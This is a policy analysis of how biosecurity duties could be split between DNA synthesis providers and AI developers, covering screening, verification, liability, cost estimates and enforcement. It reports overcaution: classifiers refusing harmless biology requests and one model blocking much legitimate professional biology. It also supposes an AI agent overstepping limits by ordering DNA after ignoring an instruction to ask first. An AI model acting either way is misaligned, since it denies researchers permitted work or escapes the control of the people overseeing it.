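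The bills largely avoid this problem by having someone assess the model instead of each request. A capability threshold serves the same purpose as a list of concern, since it identifies which products need more control, but it is much less precise. A DNA provider can ship a harmless gene and hold a dangerous one for review, while blocking a model also blocks every harmless use of it. The law would still need safeguards inside the product to distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones.

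#### Checking the customer

A biologist can prove her identity to an AI developer in the same way as to a DNA synthesis provider, but her purpose is harder to establish. A gene order usually belongs to a particular project, so a grant number or biosafety approval can explain it. With a chatbot, she may be asking whether a project is worth doing at all, before any committee has reviewed it.

Verifying a user once, as Anthropic does with Mythos users, would rely more on the user's institution and less on checking each use. The HHS guidance does the same when a manufacturer sells a benchtop synthesizer to a trusted laboratory. The analogy works well for advanced protein design, where most users are professionals, but poorly for general biology questions, because checking the identity of every student and patient would burden many people and add little security.

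#### Records and reports

A DNA synthesis provider's record is fairly short. It shows who ordered which sequence, where it went and why the provider approved it. A chatbot conversation might include a biologist's unpublished results, her employer's trade secrets and a question about her own health. Keeping such conversations for eight years, as the new American policy requires for DNA orders, would create a much more tempting target for thieves. A developer could keep only the exchanges its classifier flagged, but it would then lose harmless-looking questions whose significance sometimes becomes clear only later.

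The reporting duty is hard to apply to AI developers because their systems are used so heavily. If a developer handled 100 million conversations a day and its system wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would have 1,000 false alarms a day. No police force could usefully investigate them all. DNA providers have fewer orders and can ask a customer to explain an order before reporting it. A workable duty for developers would probably need a similar stage, in which trained staff reviewed an account, looked for a sustained pattern and reported only what they could not explain.

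#### Audits

An inspector can test a DNA screener by submitting sequences from the official list and counting how many it catches. A result of 95 out of 100 is easy to understand, even if people disagree about whether it is good enough. The inspector can also submit harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

An auditor can test a model by sending it requests it should refuse, but someone must first decide which requests those are. Auditors who use different test questions may give the same model different scores. They also have to judge partial answers, which is harder than checking whether a shipped gene matches a list of restricted sequences. A model might withhold the most sensitive detail and still save an expert a week of reading. Audits would be easier to compare if auditors shared a set of test questions and kept it secret so that developers could not train on it. The questions would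 need frequent revision as models improved, and biologists would have to agree on which answers gave real help.

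## How should responsibility be divided between AI developers and DNA providers?

In the open letter of June 2026, the heads of four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI) and two DNA providers (Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies) asked Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The letter covers only the DNA providers' share of the responsibility.

### The open letter and what it left out

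The signatories want providers and makers of synthesis machines to check requests for sequences of concern and verify that customers are legitimate. They also want providers to record every order and its sequence, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check. According to the text published by FAI, which organised the letter with IFP, people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that investigators can trace it. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff cited the open letter in his own letter to the White House science office, which said that safeguards should include both screening and traceability (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

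None of these requests would bind an AI developer. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* remarked that the letter's main point "actually has nothing to do with AI", and that OpenAI had lately seemed eager to link itself and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with responsibility. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the executives as seeking safeguards against "a threat that their own technology has helped create". A cynic could conclude that AI companies were taking credit for caution while another industry did the work.

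Defenders of the letter think it was narrow because a narrow request could succeed. Josh Wentzel of FAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that mandatory screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and that the DNA industry itself had called for it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), Ben Brooks, another signatory, calls the issue "important and tractable" and the signatories "unusual bedfellows". The signatories disagree about much of AI policy, so fewer of them would probably have signed a letter that asked for duties on AI developers.

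The AI companies' other policy proposals are better evidence of whether they were avoiding duties. The day before the letter came out, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation of the most capable models. It would require developers to assess biological and other severe risks, hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect unreleased parameters. CAISI, the federal testing body, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

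A week later, Anthropic went further and proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. In an essay published with the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that tests for risks such as biological weapons should be compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the draft bill that Anthropic offered Congress in October would allow blocking only when the risk was imminent. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that OpenAI said in September it was still lobbying for mandatory national requirements.

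These two companies, at least, accept that AI developers should share the burden with DNA providers, but the duties they propose mostly concern the model rather than its users. None of the seven elements OpenAI lists for a national framework would require a developer to find out who its users are, or clearly require it to report a user who seemed to be planning harm. DNA providers are already expected to do both.

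Companies that support rules can also shape them. Mehta and Hopkins write that screening has political momentum partly because the DNA industry supports it, but they also list regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to suit themselves, as a risk. The same caution applies when AI companies draft AI bills.

### Four principles for dividing the work

People who argue about responsibility often rely on different principles without saying so. One principle is that a duty should go to whoever has the information to carry it out. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told *Wired*, as quoted by Quartz, that a company able to make DNA should understand "what you're making and who you're making it for". A provider knows both fairly well because it has the sequence, a legal name and a shipping address. Opponents of mandatory screening object that deciding which sequences count as dangerous is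 subjective. The objection has some merit, but an official list at least gives every provider the same starting point.

By contrast, an AI developer may have weeks of conversation that reveal what someone hopes to do, but only an email address to identify them. On this principle, the developer should look for signs of dangerous intent, and the provider should check the product and the buyer's identity.

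Lawyers and economists often prefer to place a duty on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The letter's signatories call screening one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures available, which suggests that they would choose the provider. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, however, the Belfer Center identifies developers of biological design tools as the least cost avoider. The center appears to be comparing them with other companies that build AI, not with DNA providers, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Its choice is still doubtful for a tool that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls it.

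Others think that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. Providers earn money from each gene they sell, and the largest AI developers earn far more from their models. But DNA sales carried risks long before chatbots existed, so on this principle AI developers should pay only for the risk they add, and the evidence on uplift does not yet show how large that is. It is also unclear how the principle applies to a university group that gives its protein model away. The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay for screening than who should do it, since an AI company could subsidise DNA screening without inspecting any orders.

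A duty is of little use unless a court or regulator can enforce it against whoever breaks it. The leading AI developers are few, rich and easy to find. The larger DNA providers are also few and easy to find, though not rich. Volunteers who alter open-weight models and repost them may be numerous and hard to find, and may have little money.

The table applies the four principles to three situations.

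| Situation | Who has the information? | Who can prevent harm most cheaply? | Who profits? | Whom can a court reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice and nobody orders DNA | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it charges | Developer |
| A customer orders a known sequence of concern | Provider | Provider | Provider, and the developer if a paid model helped | Provider |
| A customer orders a design from an openly published biological model | Provider, in part | Developer before release, provider afterwards | Provider, and often not the developer | Provider, and the developer if it is an established institution |

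The principles lead to the same division of responsibility for chatbot advice and nearly the same one for a known sequence of concern. They conflict most over openly published biological models. There, the ability to prevent harm should probably matter most, because a duty doesn't protect anyone if the party that holds it can't act on it. The developer would then have to assess the model before publishing it, and the DNA provider would have to check later orders.

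Chan and colleagues take a similar approach, attaching an obligation to each of eight control points. Developers should evaluate models before release, guard against harmful further training and match access to risk. DNA providers should verify customers, screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and consider related orders together. The scheme also covers organisations that a simple split between developers and providers would miss, such as cloud companies, which should enforce limits on access and watch for misuse. That could matter when an open-weight model runs on rented computers and its original developer cannot see how it is used.

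For each actor, Chan and colleagues also name a weakness in current practice. Cloud companies verify customers inconsistently, funders enforce their conditions unevenly, and regulators have no binding way to verify either synthesis screening or access to models. The White House policy of November 2026 has since begun to address the gap in verifying synthesis screening for federally funded buyers.

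However, none of the eight obligations requires a company to warn another company. The scheme recommends that DNA providers share information with each other, but it doesn't recommend sharing between AI developers and DNA providers.

### A warning that never reaches the provider

Suppose an AI developer notices that a user has spent weeks asking for help with a dangerous pathogen, and closes his account in March. In June he orders a gene from a DNA provider. The sequence doesn't match anything on the official list, his name isn't on any export-control list, and his address is genuine, so the provider ships the gene. Both companies have followed their own rules. If the provider had known about the closed account, it might have asked what the gene was for.

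The developer could not easily have warned the right company. It did not know that the man would order DNA, or from whom, so it would have had to warn every provider. That would amount to a blacklist, which could treat people unfairly. Developers sometimes close accounts by mistake, providers could confuse people with similar names, and someone on the list might never learn why his orders kept being delayed. Providers would do better to treat a closed account as a reason to ask questions than as a reason to refuse an order, which is also how the first federal guidance treated a sequence match.

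#### What privacy law allows

American law makes it easier to share the fact that an account was closed than to share the user's conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. They may disclose them if the customer consents, or to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. They may generally give other customer records, such as a name, to another private company.

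Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot is this kind of service, since its users write to software rather than to other people. If it is, the developer in the example could probably tell a DNA provider that it had closed the man's account, but would probably need his consent to share what he had typed. In an emergency, it could give the authorities both. State privacy laws and the company's promises to its users might further restrict what it could share, and a false accusation could lead to a defamation suit.

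The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects the man's name as well as his messages. The developer would need a legal basis for sharing either, most likely its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against his rights. According to the regulation's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the competent authorities can be a legitimate interest. A separate article restricts how private bodies handle data about criminal offences. Reporting the man to the police would therefore carry much less legal risk for the developer than circulating his name among DNA companies.

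#### What competition law allows

Competition law should matter less between an AI developer and a DNA provider, because they rarely compete. The legal risk grows if several providers agree to turn away the same customer. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal can be one. Providers would be safer if they shared facts but each decided for itself whether to serve the customer.

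The government could offer some protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president bring companies together in voluntary agreements and give them a defence against certain competition claims. The Belfer Center describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The defence would cover only actions within the agreed plan, and it would not excuse a breach of privacy law. Warnings about customers also might not qualify as national defence preparedness.

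In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that leading AI developers can share threat intelligence. This would help OpenAI warn Anthropic about the man in the example, but Congress would have to extend it to DNA providers. The USA PATRIOT Act is a precedent for a broader rule. It protects American financial institutions that notify the Treasury from lawsuits when they tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing.

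#### A shared system for warnings

S. 3741, the Senate bill on DNA synthesis, would create a shared mechanism for spotting suspicious patterns across DNA providers. Congress could let AI developers contribute to it. The mechanism's operator might hold the developers' warnings and alert a provider only when a customer matched one, so that no company received the whole list.

Cryptography might reduce the exposure further. Chan and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a system that compares a customer's sequence with a database of hazards without revealing either to the other side. A similar method might work for names. But the provider would still learn something damaging about a real person from a match, so the law would have to specify who could see the match, how long they could keep it and how the customer could challenge it.

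For now, the most plausible link between the two companies is the FBI. Under the new American policy, screeners will report flagged orders to the authorities, but nothing would flag the order in the example. The FBI would connect the two events only if the developer reported the man and an agent then thought to ask DNA providers about him.

### Orders placed by AI agents

AI agents can already plan experiments and write working instructions for laboratory robots, so ordering the DNA for an experiment is a fairly small further step. But an agent cannot hold a grant or go to prison, and a DNA provider still needs a customer to verify.

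Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, software can form a valid contract if its actions are legally attributable to the person who will be bound. In most cases, that would be the person or institution using the AI agent. The White House policy similarly makes the funded institution responsible for where it buys, so a university whose agent used an unlisted supplier would presumably have broken the rule itself. But neither the Act nor the policy settles who should be held responsible if the agent orders something dangerous.

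Chan and colleagues would put much of the responsibility on whoever runs the laboratory. They want a person to authorise any safety-critical step, agents to have only the permissions they need, and laboratories to keep logs that nobody can alter. For DNA orders, that could mean that a scientist approves each purchase and the provider records her name. If the screener flags an order, the provider should question her and confirm her answers with her institution, rather than accept a research plan from the agent.

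If the scientist chose the sequence, she should answer for it as if she had placed the order herself. Responsibility is harder to assign if she told the agent to order whatever the project needed and never checked what it chose. Her laboratory was careless, but the developer may share the blame if it sold the agent for laboratory work without safeguards against ordering a sequence of concern. The developer's share would grow if the agent had ignored an instruction to ask first. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, fits this last case best. The DNA provider remains responsible for its own checks in all three cases, because a dangerous gene is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent ordered it.

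Investigators could often tell from complete logs which of these things had happened. The laboratory, the developer and the provider may each hold only part of the record, so all three would need to keep their logs.

### Liability for biological misuse

If someone used an AI model to carry out a biological attack in the United States, the victims could sue the developer under ordinary state tort law. As the Belfer Center explains, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them actual harm. Causation would be especially hard to prove because the attacker's own crime comes between the model's answer and the injury, and the developer could argue that the same help was available in a library. According to Chan and colleagues, it is still unclear whether an openly released model adds anything to what published sequences and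 search tools already offer.

#### The case for liability

The main argument for liability is that it gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought to require. Take a safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected damage it prevents is:

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $10 billion = $500,000 a year

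A developer that expected to pay for all the harm from an attack would buy the safeguard. The figures are invented, and real probabilities are much less certain. Liability could also compensate victims, which a fine paid to the government usually does not.

The Belfer Center describes two ways a new law could define an AI developer's liability. The first is negligence, as in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the center, the bill would have given a developer a good defence if it had written and followed a proper safety plan, but would have presumed it negligent if it had skipped its tests, unless it could show otherwise. The second is strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Supporters compare an AI model to a wild animal, whose owner must pay for the injuries it causes no matter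 how careful the owner was, because neither training nor a cage entirely removes the danger.

Strict liability would spare courts from deciding which safeguards were reasonable, which is hard while the industry has no agreed standards. But comparing AI to an animal works better for an agent that acts against instructions than for a model that a criminal deliberately misuses. Negligence seems fairer for deliberate misuse, particularly if regulators first set standards that courts can apply.

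#### The case against

By the same calculation, liability would be weakest against small developers, including some that make biological models. A company with only $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it an expected $2,500 a year, far less than the $200,000 cost. Lawsuits also come only after people have died. The Belfer Center accepts that they should not be the main way to prevent harm on this scale, and wants liability to back up safety rules and controls on access. OpenAI, which has its own reasons to agree, says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that it favours preventing harm over "relying primarily on accountability afterward".

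Liability could also make developers too cautious. A company that faces a ruinous lawsuit if it helps an attacker, but loses only one subscription if it refuses a vaccine researcher, will tend to refuse. University groups might stop publishing useful tools. Legal scholars also disagree about whether liability for a model's answers would restrict constitutionally protected speech. If it would, courts might examine the law more strictly. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is probably a weaker defence. The Belfer Center argues that a biological design tool generates its own sequences rather than publishing someone else's.

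One compromise is to protect developers from liability if they take specified precautions. The center recommends "liability safe harbors" for organisations that use independent audits, thorough adversarial testing and sequence screening. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, but a safe harbor that depends on precautions is not necessarily a blanket one. However, if passing one annual audit gave complete protection, a developer would have little reason to fix a problem that the auditor had missed.

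Liability should also leave DNA providers with a reason to be careful. If victims could recover damages only from the AI company, which will often be the richer defendant, a provider that shipped the DNA without screening it might be penalized too little. Many states already let juries divide fault among several defendants, and a new law could preserve that.

The Belfer Center also raises an option closer to a DNA provider's duty to know its customers. Congress could require developers to verify the users of restricted models, with strict civil penalties for failing to do so, like those the Treasury imposes for breaches of sanctions. A developer that skipped the check would owe a penalty even if nobody was harmed, and no court would have to trace an attack back through months of laboratory work to a chatbot conversation.

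## What would the duties cost, and who would pay?

Researchers have estimated the cost of requiring DNA providers to screen orders, but there appears to be no comparable estimate for duties on AI developers. The estimates for providers suggest screening would add little to the cost of research and would probably be worth the money, mainly because pandemics are so expensive. AI developers have published some figures on how much classifiers cost to run and how often they refuse harmless requests, but very little else.

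### RAND's estimate for the European Union

The most detailed study is RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), partly funded by a gift from Sentinel Bio. It compares three ways to increase screening: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research grants, and a legal mandate like the one in the proposed Biotech Act. All three would apply to orders longer than 50 base pairs.

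The researchers built a model with more than 200 inputs, such as the time it takes to check a customer and the yearly chance of a pandemic. They ran it 1,000 times, each time drawing random values for the uncertain inputs. The table shows yearly averages over ten years, with the range of the middle 90 percent of results in brackets.

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Share of attacks stopped |
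|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million (−€40 million to €720 million) | 1% |
| Condition on grants | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million (−€70 million to €3.25 billion) | 6% |
| Mandate | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion (−€400 million to €14 billion) | 35% |

The study's summary gives a larger net benefit for the mandate, €4.6 billion a year, but that figure is for 2036, when the market will be bigger. Nearly half of the mandate's benefit comes from preventing accidents, for instance when a laboratory orders something it is not equipped to handle.

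Governments would pay less than €20 million of the mandate's yearly cost. Providers would pay €270 million, and researchers would spend €69 million on paperwork and changes to how they order. Another €310 million or so is the value of research that would be delayed, abandoned or moved abroad. RAND Europe does not predict how much of the €270 million providers would pass on to customers. If they passed on all of it, ordering DNA would cost about 20 percent more. Synthetic DNA is usually less than 1 percent of a research budget, so research would become at most 0.2 percent more expensive.

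#### How the study treats a rare catastrophe

Most of the benefit comes from making a very unlikely event slightly less likely. RAND Europe assumes a 1 percent chance in 2027 of a human-caused event about as harmful as COVID-19, based on an expert survey that suggested 1.5 percent a year. It estimates that such an event would cause €12 trillion to €28 trillion of harm to the EU.

A 1 percent annual chance of losing €20 trillion is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. The study estimates that the mandate would prevent only €2.9 billion of harm in 2027, about 1.5 percent of that loss, because most such events would not start with an order of synthetic DNA in the EU, and screening would not stop all of those that did. In a typical year, the EU would therefore pay several hundred million euros and see no obvious return, like someone who buys fire insurance.

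The researchers also calculated how wrong some of their assumptions would have to be before the mandate stopped being worthwhile. On average, its costs would exceed its benefits in 2036 if any one of these were true:

- the yearly chance of such a pandemic were below 0.06 percent, or about once in 1,700 years;
- the expected harm from each large event were less than €1 trillion;
- fewer than 20 percent of orders complied;
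- more than 11 percent of current research stopped or left the EU, compared with the 0.6 percent that the researchers expect.

These wide margins are the best reason to trust the overall result. But the chance of a pandemic is expert opinion, with no long record of engineered pandemics to check it against. In about 7 percent of the simulations, the mandate cost more than it saved. The evidence on business behaviour is also thin, because the researchers interviewed only three providers, one screening expert and one customer.

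An earlier British analysis found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. Hovde, Weathers and Franz expect broadly similar results in the United States (*Competitive Compliance*, 2026). The British and European studies are not independent, because RAND Europe adapted its model from the British one.

### The cost per order and per firm

RAND Europe assumes that a provider spends €100 checking the customer behind each flagged order, and that new rules would lead providers to flag between 0.5 and 4 percent of orders. That averages €0.50 to €4 across all orders. The real cost may be lower, since some companies report spending only $20 per check. Screening software is cheap or free, and most of the money goes on staff who question customers and review their answers. Under a legal duty, providers would also have to pay for lawyers, audits and internal procedures, which the researchers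 expect to cost roughly one to three times as much as the screening itself.

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff document supporting the proposed law, bases its estimate on the number of firms rather than orders. It counts about 100 EU companies in scope and assumes that 70 percent of them do not yet check their customers. If each of those hired one biosecurity specialist and bought the necessary tools, together they would spend €10.5 million a year, or roughly €150,000 each.

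The European Commission concludes that the benefits are 16 times the costs, including costs to governments and customers and the research that might be lost. That ratio is probably too high, because the Commission reduced RAND's cost estimate to cover only custom-made DNA and RNA, about half of the market, but kept RAND's estimate of the benefits for the whole market. RAND's figures for 2027 give a ratio of about seven to one. The Commission also proposed the law without a formal impact assessment, saying the matter was too urgent to wait for one.

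### Why providers that screen want a mandate

A provider that screens pays for a check that mostly benefits other people. Its customers get the same DNA, sometimes later and at a higher price. A competitor that skips the check can charge less, so each provider has a reason to screen less than would be best for society. RAND Europe interviewed a few providers, and most favoured a mandate because they struggle to compete with companies that do not screen.

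Nobody knows how many DNA companies don't screen their orders. RAND Europe cites a map of 1,000 companies in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are largely unknown. Experts cited by Hovde and colleagues estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. That estimate could be right even if most companies don't screen, since the largest companies handle a big share of orders and are more likely to screen.

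The disadvantage to providers that screen may grow. The European Commission expects DNA to keep getting cheaper, so unless screening gets cheaper too, its fixed cost could become a larger part of the price. Under a mandate, a provider that already screens would pay little more than it does now, while its less careful competitors would have to catch up. Large providers therefore have a commercial reason to ask for a mandate. They also fear that a single incident, or even a near miss, could ruin the whole industry's reputation.

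### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

Some policymakers suspect that large providers want a mandate because it would burden their smaller rivals. At the Commission's estimate of €150,000 a year, a hypothetical firm with 100,000 orders a year would pay €1.50 per order, while one with 1,000 orders would pay €150. RAND Europe agrees that large providers could absorb the costs more easily, but it did not have the time or budget to estimate them fully by firm size.

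Hovde and colleagues, who support a mandate, reply that screening costs do not keep new firms out. About four companies control much of the market for routine DNA because they can make it cheaply in bulk. Smaller firms mostly make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost, and they often work closely with their customers. The government could let a start-up document those relationships instead of building an automated system.

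They also argue that a mandate could reduce some costs. Nearly all the providers and scientists they interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening today is not knowing what counts as good enough. Providers cannot tell whether they are spending too much, and scientists cannot predict which orders will be held up or what documents they will need.

This reply is fairly convincing for specialised firms but less so for a small firm that sells cheap, routine DNA. Such a firm would probably have to pay an outside screener, as the American policy of November 2026 allows, to share the cost of staff with other firms.

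### What safeguards cost AI developers

The available figures on classifiers come from Anthropic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version made the company's models 23.7 percent more expensive to run. A newer version adds only about 1 percent, because a cheap check examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers for biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of running costs in some models.

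For a developer that spends a hypothetical $1 billion a year running its models, these percentages would come to $10 million with the newer classifiers, about $50 million at Amodei's figure and $237 million with the first version.

Running costs grow with use, so they don't fall disproportionately on small developers, but the cost of building and testing a classifier is mostly fixed. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's newer system. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that testing would cost more than $340,000, not including the salaries of the people who built the system. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but it could exceed the entire budget of a university group that gives away a protein model.

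There appear to be no published estimates of what developers spend on testing models for dangerous biological abilities, verifying users or having staff review suspicious accounts. The cost of the independent audits that Congress is considering is also unclear. RAND compared the cost of a general duty on DNA providers with the harm it would prevent, but no one has done the same for AI developers.

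Figures from the DNA industry give only a very rough idea of what verification would cost. RAND assumes that a careful check by staff costs €100, while a study cited by the European Commission found that AI tools could cut the cost of verifying a customer from €1 to €0.20. Verifying 100,000 biologists could therefore cost from €20,000 to €10 million, depending on how much of the work software can do. Even €10 million would be a small sum for a leading developer.

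Amodei complains that classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins and fears that rivals will save money by removing theirs. He calls this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each company gains by dropping a safeguard that all would be better off keeping. DNA providers face the same problem. While safeguards remain voluntary, a careful developer can't easily raise its prices to pay for them. If every developer had to use them, users would probably pay part of the cost.

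### Researchers who are refused or delayed

DNA providers currently refuse fewer than one in 100,000 legitimate orders, according to RAND Europe. It expects new rules to raise the rate to between 10 and 110 in 100,000, because the risk of legal trouble will make providers more cautious. Each lost order would cost the EU about €1,000 on average. The researcher might make the DNA in their own laboratory, move the work abroad or give it up. Delays would be much more common than refusals, since up to 4 percent of orders would need a review.

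To reduce delays, Hovde and colleagues suggest securely sharing the list of institutions already registered to work with dangerous agents, so that screeners could clear researchers at those institutions in advance. They compare this to the American scheme that lets approved travellers pass through airport security faster.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, a rise too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the newer version refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

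These rates are averages over all users, few of whom are biologists. Suppose that one request in 200 concerns advanced biology, and that all the mistaken refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would then mean that the model refused 10 percent of harmless requests about advanced biology. The true share of such requests is unknown, but biologists could face a serious obstacle even when the average rate is very low.

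The published rates are also of little use for judging Claude Fable, whose safeguards deliberately block much harmless professional biology. There seems to be no public figure for how often any leading model refuses working biologists. Developers could fairly easily measure this among verified users, and a regulator that wanted to know how much safeguards hinder research should ask for it.

### Why most flagged users would be innocent

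Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if hardly anyone is malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a model for biology and ten of them want to cause harm. A classifier that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag about 1,000 innocent people.

- Malicious users flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Legitimate users flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
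- Share of flagged users who are malicious: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The classifier correctly clears 99.9 percent of legitimate users, but about 99 percent of the users it flags are legitimate. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, 100 of the 109 flagged users would be legitimate. DNA providers have the same problem on a smaller scale, since RAND Europe expects them to release 95 to 99 percent of flagged orders after review.

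Staff would therefore have to review each flag before the developer acted on it. If each review took half an hour, the 1,009 cases would take about 500 hours, or a month's work for roughly three full-time employees. Reviewers would also make mistakes. If they recognised all nine malicious users and cleared 95 percent of the innocent ones, 50 innocent people would remain under suspicion and would need a way to appeal.

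Managed access could reduce the number of cases to review. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 innocent users flagged were professional biologists whom the developer could have verified beforehand. Reviewers would then have about 209 cases instead of 1,009, and about 4 percent would involve malicious users. This works only if none of the malicious users gets verified. The remaining 200 innocent users would probably include many students, hobbyists and scientists at little-known institutions.

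### Would the duties slow medicine or help rival countries?

If biological research is as valuable as some economists think, even small delays could be costly. RAND Europe uses an estimate that such research is worth 50 to 300 times what it costs. The study includes the value of research lost soon after the rules take effect, but not the full long-term effect on innovation and competitiveness, so it probably underestimates the damage to research. The underestimate would have to be large to change the conclusion about a mandate. A serious incident could also hold back research. The European Commission cites a RAND estimate that the public reaction could cost €10 billion in lost future research.

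Another worry is that strict rules would help China. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that the American biotechnology industry increasingly buys cheap, bulk DNA from Chinese companies, only one of which had declared that it followed the 2024 American framework. A mandate covering all sales to Americans would apply to those companies too, which is why AEI argues that it would protect American providers rather than handicap them.

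That argument works for sales within the United States but not for exports. If American providers also had to screen foreign orders, as the Senate bill might require, they could lose customers to companies that do not screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit screening mandate. Still, if screening costs only a few euros per order, most customers are unlikely to change supplier over the cost. Delays might matter more to them.

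An extra 1 to 5 percent in running costs is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI. Restricting what models can do might have a larger effect. If American developers limited protein design to verified users, and a foreign company released a similar model without restrictions, some American drug researchers would switch to it. The United States would lose business and gain little security. Quick verification would weaken this objection, as it does the one about AI's defensive uses.

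Similar rules in other countries would also weaken it. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships do not want a major bioterrorist attack.

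## Can the duties be enforced?

To enforce a duty, a government has to define it, know who owes it, test whether they comply and penalise those who do not. American rules for DNA providers will soon come fairly close to meeting all four requirements, at least for sales to federally funded buyers. The laws on the largest general-purpose models apply to a short list of companies and carry real fines, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough. For biological AI models, almost none of the four requirements is met.

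### How providers and developers compare

| What enforcement needs | DNA providers | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Developers of biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined duty | Screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides and verify customers, if they want federally funded buyers | Assess and reduce severe risks (EU); publish a safety framework and follow it (California) | Probably none that concerns misuse |
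| A known set of parties | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA worldwide, and many more makers of short pieces | A handful of large companies | The makers of more than 1,100 tools in 76 countries |
| A test of compliance | NIST will test screeners and suppliers | Many tests, but no agreed pass mark | A few research benchmarks |
| A penalty | Buyers can lose federal funding, and suppliers can lose those buyers | Fines in the EU and California | None, unless a funder imposes one |

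The definition is unfinished even for DNA. NIST still has to write its screening standards, and IFP points out that governments "can't enforce a standard that doesn't exist". NIST could build on the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry and research group that has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

Testing matters because companies are poor judges of their own compliance. Under the 2024 framework, DNA providers attested to their own compliance, and IFP reports that independent tests later found that some screened poorly. Most of those tests remain unpublished to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders cannot verify all of the findings.

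AI developers are now in roughly the same position as DNA providers were in 2024. The Belfer Center complains that developers assess their own compliance and face no consequence for weakening a commitment. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced promises to pause development with reports and plans for reducing risk. California can fine a large developer that breaks the rules in its own published framework, but the state cannot make it write stricter ones. The duty to have a framework is enforceable because a court can easily establish whether one exists, but it is not very protective.

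### A standard that inspectors could measure

Sentinel Bio has set two targets for 2030 that an inspector could check. It wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The second figure presumably refers only to providers that screen, since the others would identify nothing. If so, meeting both targets would mean effective screening at about 72 percent of companies (0.8 × 0.9).

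Screening may deter attackers even if some providers don't do it. IFP's field guide, written by Sentinel Bio staff, describes a model of an attacker who may give up, choose a provider, meet a check, be reported or try again. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent made little difference, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50 or 60 percent. An attacker who cannot tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. The guide compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one.

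The argument depends heavily on attackers not knowing which companies screen, so the guide warns against publishing lists of those that do. The new American policy does the opposite, because buyers need a public list of approved suppliers. A general mandate would ease the conflict, since an attacker would have to assume that any provider in the country might screen.

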